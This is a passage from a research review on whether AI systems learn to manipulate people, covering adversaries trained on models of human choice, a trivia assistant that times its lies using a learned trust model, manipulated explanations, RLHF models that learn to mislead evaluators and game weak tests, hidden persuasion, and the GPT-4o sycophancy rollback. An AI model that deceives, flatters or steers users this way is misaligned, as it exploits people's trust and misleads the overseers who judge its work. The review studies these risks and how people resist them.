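Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and 12 points with the fitted one, but made no measurable difference with people. The assistant trained with the fitted simulator did well with both simulators and also did better with people. On a separate test of real-world tasks, using a larger language model for the fitted simulator helped, but using one for the role-playing simulator made no clear difference. The study tested helpfulness, not manipulation, but it shows that a large improvement with a simulated user may not carry over to people at all.

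A smaller study supports the same conclusion. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that searches for instructions to make simulated customers behave more like real ones. Human judges who saw only the transcripts judged these customers to be human about 80% of the time, the same rate as for real people, compared with 46.5% for the ordinary simulator. In 239 chats with 36 people, an agent trained partly with these customers completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with ordinary ones. With roughly 120 chats per agent, this difference could easily be due to chance. Unwanted actions also fell from 18.6% to 10.2%, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

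Making a simulator harder to deal with doesn't automatically help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences of the simulated customer's replies from the agent. With a standard training method, agents trained on these incomplete replies handled them no better, beyond chance variation, than agents trained on complete ones.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built a simulator from human conversations and people's own accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their requirements or not answering questions. They then froze the simulator and used it to train an agent. This agent did better with nine unfamiliar simulated users than one trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, but Suh and colleagues' role-playing results show that doing better with an unfamiliar simulator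 doesn't guarantee doing better with people.

Phan and colleagues also report that an agent running on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% when the strongest commercial models simulated the users. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with real users and an older agent. If Phan and colleagues took their figure from that study, some of the gap may come from a better agent rather than easier users.

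### From easy to learn to easy to use on people

A chatbot would probably need many more conversations to learn the same tricks from people than from the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' study. Their simulator rated every reply on a fine scale and followed the same instructions every time, while people use feedback buttons only occasionally and for many different reasons. A popular product has plenty of conversations, however, so this would slow the learning rather than prevent it.

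Simulators are also more cooperative than people, which suggests that some tricks will work less well on real people. But an uncooperative customer, such as one who complains about every delay, can still believe a false claim about a refund. Zhou and colleagues measured manners, information, complaints and ratings, but not how often simulated and real customers believed something false.

If simulated users all respond alike, a chatbot may learn a trick that works on all of them but fails with most people. More varied users would prevent this, but variety also gives the chatbot a reason to learn who is vulnerable, as the experiment with 2% vulnerable users shows. AlphaExploitem also learned a general ability to exploit weak poker players by training against many different ones.

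Some tricks depend on a weakness that simulated users and people share. Neither a simulated customer nor a real one can see the tool's error message, so the false booking confirmation should earn good ratings from people too, at least at first. A person who later turns up at the airport without a ticket may leave a bad rating, stop using the product or check the next booking. The simulated conversation ends before any of this could happen, so these reactions don't affect the reward. Training on immediate ratings from real people would miss them too.

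Better simulators won't remove this risk, because they should reproduce people's weaknesses along with their other habits. Training with Suh and colleagues' fitted simulator produced an assistant that people preferred, while training with the role-playing simulator did not. If a developer rewarded approval or sales instead of good help, an assistant trained with the fitted simulator would probably also learn manipulation that works better on people.

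## Learned manipulation tested on people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested whether tricks learned on a model of a person work on real people. For each of three simple tasks, they fitted a model to people's recorded behaviour, trained an adversary against it, and then tried the adversary on new people.

The researchers started with records of people doing an ordinary version of each task. The records for one task came from an earlier study. They trained a small neural network, the "learner model", to predict each person's next action from what had happened so far. They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it. Training directly on people was impractical because some of the adversaries trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. The adversary controlled part of the task, such as which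 choices paid off, and earned a reward when the model behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

The network was frozen, but its choices still depended on the rewards it had received, as a person's would. The adversary therefore trained against a predictable learner, as the deceivers do in the theory of count-based learners.

### Steering a simple choice

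In the first task, a player chooses between two squares 100 times. After each choice, a smiley face means the player has earned a cent and a sad face means they haven't. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. Its aim is to get the player to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it can't just assign more rewards to the target.

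The learner model, which the researchers had fitted to 484 people, chose the target 76.4% of the time, while the 157 new people chose it 70% of the time. An unbiased player would choose it 50% of the time, so the bias in people was about three quarters as large as in the model. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the two groups of people may partly explain the gap.

In simulations, the adversary starts by putting rewards on the target square several times in a row. Once the player has settled on the target, the adversary assigns the other square's rewards to rounds when the player probably won't choose it, so most of them go unseen. It then rewards the target only occasionally, which saves rewards for later and hardly changes the player's preference. If the player tries the other square, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. In one simulation, the player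 tended to return to the target after a single unrewarded try of the other square, and the adversary learned to put a reward on the other square just after the player had left it.

The player always receives exactly what the adversary assigned to the chosen square, so the feedback is never false. This is still deception in the wider sense, because the player comes to expect more from the target square even though both squares have the same number of rewards.

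The best tactics depend on how the player learns. The researchers trained a second adversary to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. They then tested each adversary on the other's opponent. The table shows how often each opponent chose the target option.

| Adversary trained to steer | Model of people | Model of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
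| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect when used against the other learner. Dezfouli and colleagues tested these swaps only on models, so the 58.1% is a prediction of how people would respond to the Q-learning adversary.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had introduced the task and found a similar effect in simulations with reward schedules written in advance. A Q-learner chose the target 64% of the time under a schedule optimised for Q-learning, 55% under one designed by intuition, and 53% under one optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice.

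In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) held a competition between teams that tried to steer people with either quantitative models or psychological principles. CATIE had been nearly useless for steering a Q-learner, but it influenced people's choices more effectively than Q-learning models did, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*.

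Manipulating people may not require a learned model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (2025) describes a hand-designed entry based on the idea that people like regularity. The target option paid out in an easy-to-follow pattern, with gradually longer gaps between rewards, and choosing the other option interrupted the pattern. People chose the target roughly 67% of the time. The paper reports that this entry beat all the others, which is hard to reconcile with CATIE's success unless the two comparisons covered different groups of entries. The 67% is close to the trained adversary's 70%, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

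### Attention and trust

In the second task, 350 symbols appeared one after another. Players were supposed to press the space bar for the common symbol, which made up 90% of the sequence, and do nothing for the rare one. The adversary chose when the rare symbols appeared but couldn't change how many there were. It also had no access to the players' responses, so it had to use the same approach for everyone.

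People made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary ordered the symbols and 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press the bar by mistake. It didn't put them all there, presumably because people would have become alert again. The effect is modest and has more to do with lapses of attention than with deception.

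The third task is much closer to a confidence trick. People played an investor and the adversary played a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor received 20 units and could send any part of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible for itself. It returned a large share in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little at first, the adversary returned up to 75% to encourage larger investments. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments, though slightly less than it had earned against the learner model.

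This adversary had learned to build up an investor's expectations in order to betray them. By the time the investor could see the pattern, few rounds were left to act on it. Someone who had played several such games might be more careful in the next one.

The researchers trained another adversary to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. For example, if an investor sent 10 units, the trustee received 30 and returned about 10, leaving each player with 20. This adversary produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did, so the same method can be used to make outcomes fairer.

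### Unsuspecting subjects and imperfect models

The subjects in these experiments didn't know that an adversary was trying to steer them. In the choice task, a player who knew could toss a coin before every choice and, on average, choose the target half the time and collect 25 rewards, whatever the adversary did. The 70% figure therefore applies to people who trust the task and learn from it in the usual way, and it could be much lower for people who are looking for a trick.

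Another limitation is that the learner model was trained on people doing ordinary versions of the tasks. Its predictions may be wrong in some of the unusual situations the adversary uses to produce the target behaviour. The adversary could then learn tricks that work only on the model, much as the Go attackers learned to exploit one version of KataGo. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this by using very small networks, with at most ten units. They also suggest testing the adversary on people, adding the new data to the model's training set and repeating the process. If their model did contain such errors, an adversary trained on a more accurate one might steer people more strongly.

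Fitting the model to people probably matters a great deal. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) tested tiny changes to images, designed to fool neural networks that classify images rather than networks that imitate people's choices. In one experiment, people chose the answer favoured by the change 52% of the time, against 50% by chance, while a neural network did so 85.3% of the time. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that a weakness in a neural network is a poor guide to human weaknesses unless the network has learned to behave like people.

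Averages also hide differences between people. *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the choice and attention tasks with even smaller networks of only four units. This made it possible to work out where a player's preference would settle if the same event kept happening, such as choosing one square and getting nothing.

In the choice task, George and colleagues found that the adversary changed how people responded to getting no reward but did not significantly change how they responded to a reward. The preference after repeated failures on one square moved from −0.24 to +1.11 on a log-odds scale. If positive numbers mean a preference for that square, people chose it 44% of the time before the manipulation and 75% after. They would then be staying with an option that had stopped giving rewards, which is necessary for the adversary to save rewards for later.

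George and colleagues classed 36% of people as resistant. These people had almost no preference between the options at baseline, and the baseline measure predicted susceptibility (correlation −0.60). They propose using such measurements to identify vulnerable users in advance and to detect when a system is steering people, but a manipulator could use the same measurements to choose targets.

Testing the prediction requires recording people's normal behaviour before any manipulation begins. The original experiment has no such baseline because the adversary was active from the first choice. If researchers measured susceptibility as the change from baseline, random error in the baseline would by itself produce some negative correlation between the two.

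### An adviser that turns hostile

Unlike the adversary in the choice task, which controlled the rewards, the one in *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) could only give advice. Twenty-five teams of three university students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with help from an AI assistant. Each student first answered alone. The team then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among the students and the assistant according to how much they trusted each one's answer. The team's score was the total points it had given to those who were right.

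For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it tried to lower the team's score. When it lied, it backed the answer of whichever mistaken student had been most accurate so far. If all three students were right, it gave the right answer too.

Each lie could cost the team points immediately but would also reduce the team's trust in the assistant. To decide when to lie, the assistant needed a model of how trust changes, and the researchers compared two. The first came from psychological research and counts successes and failures. Before an adjustment that makes the shares for all four players add up to 1, the average trust in a player is

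$$\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f},$$

where $n_s$ and $n_f$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen so far, and $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how much each kind matters. If both weights are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 9/12, or 75%. The second model was a small neural network that learned from how teams had actually divided their points.

The attack based on the learned model significantly reduced the scores of the 13 teams that faced it (p < 0.01; a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time). The attack based on the psychological model also lowered the average scores of the 12 teams that faced it, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05).

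The researchers measured the harm by comparing the last 15 rounds with the first ten. No team had a helpful assistant throughout, so tiredness or harder questions could account for some of the decline. An assistant that started making more mistakes would also have lowered scores. The difference between the two attacks is better evidence that a good model of trust helps an attacker, but the two assistants also had different reward formulas and planned different numbers of rounds ahead, so the trust models may not explain all of that difference.

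The teams adapted to the stronger attack by giving steadily fewer points to the answer the assistant had chosen, but Musaffar and colleagues found that this distrust came only after significant harm. The teams also didn't learn to trust their best player more or their worst player less, perhaps because when the assistant lied, it sided with whoever had been most accurate. They found out the right answer after every round, whereas feedback in most real work is slower. Slower feedback would make it harder for people to detect a hostile adviser, but also harder for the adviser to predict how much they trusted it.

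The researchers also gave the records of these games to four language models and asked them to divide the points. All four scored significantly lower in the rounds with the attack.

### False warnings designed for rational attackers

If a learned model of people is useful because people don't behave as theory predicts, deception designed for perfectly rational opponents should work less well on people than it does in theory. Cranford, Tambe and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, tested this in a game with human attackers and a computer program as the defender.

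Six computers are worth different numbers of points, and two defenders monitor two of them. The player picks a computer to attack and may then see a warning that it is being monitored. The player can withdraw and get nothing, or continue and win points if the computer is unmonitored or lose points if it is monitored. A monitored computer always triggers the warning. An unmonitored one triggers a false warning with probability

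$$\frac{m\,L/R}{1-m},$$

where $m$ is the probability that the computer is monitored, $R$ is the reward for a successful attack and $L$ is the loss if the player is caught.

Attacking one computer in the game earned 5 if it was unmonitored and lost 5 if it was monitored, and the chance of monitoring was 36%. When the computer is unmonitored, the formula gives a false warning 56% of the time. True warnings then make up 36% of all cases and false ones another 36%, so half of all warnings are false. Attacking after a warning therefore earns nothing on average, the same as withdrawing. The formula gives just enough false warnings to leave the attacker indifferent, as the seller does with the buyer by recommending bad products.

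The theory predicts attacks in 33% of rounds, assuming that a rational attacker who is indifferent will withdraw. People attacked in 79.4% of rounds, compared with 98.4% when there were no warnings at all, so the deception had some effect, but much less than predicted. Warnings appear in about two thirds of rounds, so if people always attacked when there was no warning, they ignored about seven out of ten warnings. Telling another group how often each computer's warnings were false made little difference, and that group attacked in 81.1% of rounds.

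Much of the gap between theory and behaviour may come from the assumption that indifferent attackers withdraw. Someone who attacks after every warning loses nothing on average, so attacking isn't a mistake. Slightly fewer false warnings would have made withdrawing strictly better, but Cranford and colleagues didn't test this. They also had no group that received only true warnings, so we don't know how many warnings people would have ignored even if all of them were true.

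The researchers built a memory-based model of the attackers, which predicts the result of an attack by averaging similar past experiences, with more weight on recent ones. Its attack rates closely matched people's. A defender could use such a model to design warnings for real people rather than perfectly rational ones, much as the hostile trivia assistant used its learned model of trust.

### Explanations designed to persuade

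An adviser can also influence people without changing its advice. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied the explanations that often accompany an AI system's recommendation. These explanations give each piece of information a score meant to show how much it contributed to the recommendation.

People judged whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each task, the researchers trained a small network on the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The network predicted a person's decision from the case, the AI's recommendation and an explanation, with 65% to 79% accuracy.

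They then used this network to search for explanations that would push people towards a chosen decision. In the income task, for example, they aimed to make people overestimate men's incomes and underestimate women's. The search started from random numbers and required only that the scores add up in favour of the AI's actual recommendation. The explanations therefore gave no reliable information about how the AI had reached that recommendation.

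New participants then saw either these manipulated explanations or ones from two standard methods. The researchers measured unfairness by the gaps between groups in false positives (such as wrongly predicting a high income) and in false negatives. The manipulated explanations significantly widened the false-positive gap in the income and reoffending tasks and the false-negative gap in the political bias task. The effect in the toxicity task was weaker. In total, three of the eight comparisons were significant at the usual 5% level.

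People rated the manipulated explanations about the same as the standard ones for transparency, usefulness and trust. Each person saw only one type of explanation and made only 15 decisions, so they had little basis for noticing a problem. In another test, Li and Yin used the method to steer people towards decisions that were more likely to be correct. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks, and people again rated the explanations much like the standard ones.

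### Training on human approval

The researchers in these studies all set out to influence people in a particular way. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether a language model could learn to mislead people without anyone intending it to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually replaces human judges during training with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model stays the same while the language model trains, so it is a fixed opponent in the same loose sense as a simulated user.

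In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the other task, the model wrote programs. In a pilot study, human evaluators had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

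They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words). The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Training barely changed how often the answers were correct, but it considerably changed the evaluators' judgements.

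| Task and source of reward | Increase in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

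With the specific reward model, readers did worse than chance. The trained model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to make consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. Some were incorrect but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training. The reward models never saw the stories, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded right. The language model saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, which GPT-4o rated as too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The language model could therefore learn to argue convincingly, but it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

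Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used a newer language model, gave both models the full stories, and had the language model explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of staying near 50%. When they kept the newer language model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the stories.

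In a reply published with the critique by Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers argue that a reward model without the story simulates a person who has no time to check a long document. They also note that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. This second point supports the claim that the set-up occurs in practice, but doesn't show that a careful developer would choose it.

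The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It has less effect on the finding that misleading arguments learned from a flawed judge can work on people. Unlike the reward models, the human readers could consult the story, yet training the model still made them approve more wrong answers. Three minutes was probably too short for many of them to check the evidence. The programming result remains largely unresolved, because about a third of those problems were also cut short and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat that training with the full text.

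They didn't repeat the tests on people either. Their corrected model still gave wrong answers 28% of the time, and it's unknown whether those answers became more convincing.

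## How people adapt, in repeated experiments and in deployed products

Most participants in the experiments on learned manipulation had not seen the trick before. With more experience, a person might keep responding the same way, adjust by some predictable rule, or work out what the system is doing and try to beat it. Experiments with many rounds suggest that people do some of each, depending on the task and on what they know about their opponent.

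### Human attackers against computer defenders

In *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues had 304 people act as hackers for 50 rounds. In each round, the player attacked one of five computers or passed. The screen showed the reward for attacking each computer if it was real and the penalty if it was a decoy. The defender had a budget for only two or three decoys at a time. Players saw only the result of their own attack.

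About 100 people faced each of three defenders. The fixed defender always used the same two decoys. The randomised defender chose its decoys at random each round, using the equilibrium probabilities for a single round. The adaptive defender favoured decoys that had caught the player before, but also tried ones it had used less often.

| Defender | Most a player could expect to earn | Average earned |
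|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 750 | 612 |
| Randomised | 447 | 248 |
| Adaptive | Depends on the player's earlier moves | 173 |

People quickly found the fixed defender's weakness and took about 80% of the available points. Against the randomised defender, the best plan was to attack one particular computer every time. Players who attacked it earned 15 points when it was real and lost 5 when it was a decoy, which happened in 30% of rounds. But players often switched after a loss, even though decoys were drawn independently each round.

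People earned 30% less against the adaptive defender than against the randomised one, even though the adaptive defender had no model of its opponent. The difference appeared only after at least 20 rounds. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that people were largely unable to learn the adaptive defender's strategy.

Two fairly simple models reproduced people's choices best. One was a version of Thompson sampling, an algorithm that tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best, and the other was a memory-based model of the kind that Cranford and colleagues used. This makes the players look more like predictable learners than active searchers. However, the researchers fitted the memory model separately for each defender and got very different settings, with old experiences losing influence much faster against the fixed defender than against the adaptive one. A manipulator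 who fitted a model to people in one situation might therefore predict them badly in another.

### Learning to expect a lie

In theory, a rational listener discounts cheap talk correctly. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested this with senders who had private information and receivers who acted on their messages. As the theory predicts, senders passed on less information when their interests were further from the receivers'. But senders were more truthful, and receivers relied on their messages more, than in the most informative equilibrium. This trust apparently did receivers little harm, because average payoffs on both sides were close to the predicted ones.

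It is less clear whether the extra honesty and trust fade with experience. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* summarises 25 years of such experiments and describes senders who add some amount to the truth, which receivers could learn to subtract. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), exaggeration increased over time and communication broke down. But that game had two competing senders whose aims the receiver didn't know, so the same may not happen with one sender. Complexity also seems to matter, since people in *Cheap Talk Games* played closer to equilibrium with three possible states than with five.

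Ettinger and Jehiel later tested their theory, in which victims know how often others lie but not when. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2020), each pair of players interacted for 20 periods. In every period, the sender learned which of two equally likely states was true and sent a message. The receiver chose a number between the two states, based on how much they trusted the message, and then learned the truth. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other.

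One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth, and the software gave each of them about ten lies to use. Receivers knew the share of computers and that human senders lied half the time on average, but in the main version they didn't know what those senders were paid for.

About 28% of human senders told the truth four times and then lied in the fifth period, twice the equilibrium rate of 14%. They averaged 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier. A receiver who had heard four true messages was slightly more likely to be facing a person about to lie than a truthful computer. Yet 57% of these receivers never became more cautious as the true messages accumulated, even in the fifth period. Only 24% grew more trusting and then became wary when the stakes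 rose, and this group earned more.

Everyone played the game five times with new partners. The overall share of trusting receivers was 56% at both the start and the end, but this average doesn't show what individuals learned. In the last two games, 30% of receivers who had previously met the trick were wary in the fifth period, compared with 3% of those who hadn't. Since the software paired players at random, whether a receiver had met the trick was largely luck, so the experience itself probably made the difference.

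Receivers learned faster in sessions where they knew that human senders profited from their mistakes. In the last two games of those sessions, 60% of receivers who had met the trick were wary, compared with 17% of those who hadn't. The trick gave senders a clear advantage in the first two games but not after that. These groups are small, but the pattern is fairly consistent. People learned from being deceived, and knowing the sender's motive helped them draw the right lesson.

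Ettinger and Jehiel point out that, outside the laboratory, newcomers keep replacing experienced people. A trick that works only once or twice on each person can therefore remain profitable for a product that keeps gaining users.

### Refusing to be extorted

People can also resist when doing so costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The students' instructions didn't reveal that the opponent was a program.

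The most extortionate program never cooperated after the student had defected, and cooperated only 54% to 69% of the time after the student had cooperated. With these probabilities, the program gains about three cents for every cent the student gains above the payoff for mutual defection. The student still earns the most by always cooperating. The most generous program always returned cooperation and sometimes forgave defection. None of this depends on the student believing something false, so the experiment tests resistance to unfair treatment rather than to lies.

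Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against the two extortionate programs and 67.7% against the two generous ones. The strongest extortioner earned more than its opponents, but its €0.192 per round was less than the most generous program's €0.237. Resistance was also expensive for the students. They earned an average of €7.65 against the strongest extortioner and €16.78 against the most generous program, excluding a €10 fee for taking part. When a student cut cooperation by 10%, the extortioner lost €0.029 per round and the student lost €0.011.

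A learner who cared only about money should eventually have given in, as the simulated firm did when its rival tied their profits together. Hilbe and colleagues think the students cared about fairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. But much of the resistance could also come from students usually copying the other player's last move. They cooperated 81.1% of the time if the other player had just cooperated, and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Someone who does this will resist an extortioner even without recognising the strategy.

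In later experiments, people tried extortion themselves. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) reports that they succeeded only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium. In other games, cooperation broke down.

The result also depends on the players' power and incentives. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player could replace partners. Players with this power earned 27.1 cents per round if they extorted others and 22.1 cents if they didn't, while the extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players could win a €10 bonus for competing successfully. Their partners' resistance lowered the extortioners' earnings in the game, but the bonus more than made up for the loss.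 The extortioners did not become more cooperative. Users' resistance is therefore unlikely to change a system's behaviour unless it lowers whatever the system is trained to maximise.

### Meeting the same persuasive AI repeatedly

Experiments on AI persuasion usually measure a single conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks of normal behaviour, one group's chatbot began arguing against the user's view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups kept the normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

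Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect of hidden persuasion. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion encountered more than twice as many persuasive arguments as those whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

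This could have happened without people learning to resist. The chatbot never mentioned basic income to 40% of the group. When it did mention it, the passages that named the policy had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The effect of each argument may also have worn off quickly. Among people who, in the day before the final survey, had given the chatbot an opening to raise the policy, the effect was 0.099, although this comparison is less reliable because it depends on what people chose to discuss.

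Users of the manipulated chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more eager to persuade than the other group rated theirs, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much and sent about as many messages. They were paid to use it, so they had less reason to leave than ordinary customers would.

Other studies measured how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 by the follow-up. This fading is different from adaptation, because a person whose opinion drifts back may be just as easy to persuade the next time.

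Repetition can also strengthen some responses and weaken others. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), researchers had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, claimed to have experiences and feelings, and showed a personal interest in the user.

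At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The appeal of warmth faded as people got used to it, and by the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, partly because people had begun to like the cold versions more. But their attachment didn't fade. Their sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

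Developers often train models on people's short-term preferences. Kirk and colleagues infer that these preferences overestimate how much people will like such behaviour later. Measuring whether users come back wouldn't necessarily fix this, because people can become more attached to a chatbot while enjoying it less.

Repetition may make manipulation more harmful. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) links repeated exposure to manipulative replies with lower recovery rates, but this association doesn't establish that the repetition caused them.

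Long studies can also lose people who adapt by quitting. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of weekly conversations with AI models in Italy, 2,644 people registered but 814 completed all four sessions. If people who disliked being persuaded were more likely to quit, the remaining participants would look more persuadable than the original group.

### Warning people in advance

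A warning could give people some of the suspicion they would otherwise have to learn from being deceived. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that AI models can have motives other than accuracy, can follow instructions to persuade, and may present only one side.

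The warning roughly halved how much people's opinions changed. Telling people in addition which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. People's general trust in AI barely changed, so the warning seems to have made them more careful only in that conversation. But each person had only one conversation, and the protection might fade once the warning becomes familiar.

Warnings worked much less well in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the researchers had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

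| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | – |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When people used the search page, which listed sponsored books near the top, they chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. The warning and labels together reduced the chatbot's success rate by less than six percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

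One likely reason for the difference between politics and shopping is that people start a political conversation with an opinion and can resist by keeping it, whereas somebody looking for a book has to choose something. The researchers also picked the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average and people lost little by ignoring the label. Even after learning which books were sponsored, only about 5% more of those who had faced a persuasive chatbot gave up their book for a dollar. A chatbot that steered people towards worse or overpriced products would give them more reason to heed a warning, but Salvi and colleagues didn't test this.

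### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

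Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction. The trial users provided little protection because they apparently rewarded the behaviour that later caused concern, as the simulated users did in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

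OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was not behaving acceptably. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

Outside pressure was growing at the same time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Programmer and blogger Willison (2025) had heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it was monitoring, but does not say how much public criticism affected its decision.

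Users who complained, or who stopped taking the praise seriously, had adapted. The rollback also protected users who hadn't noticed anything, but they didn't learn how to recognise the next flattering model. In the laboratory experiments each person had to learn alone, whereas in a deployed product a few critics can protect a very large number of users from a trick, provided that the developer listens and can reverse the change.

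The episode doesn't establish that the thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent information, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have to compare the same model trained with and without them. We also don't know whether users would have tired of the flattery, because five days was too short to find out and people who complain in public aren't a representative sample.

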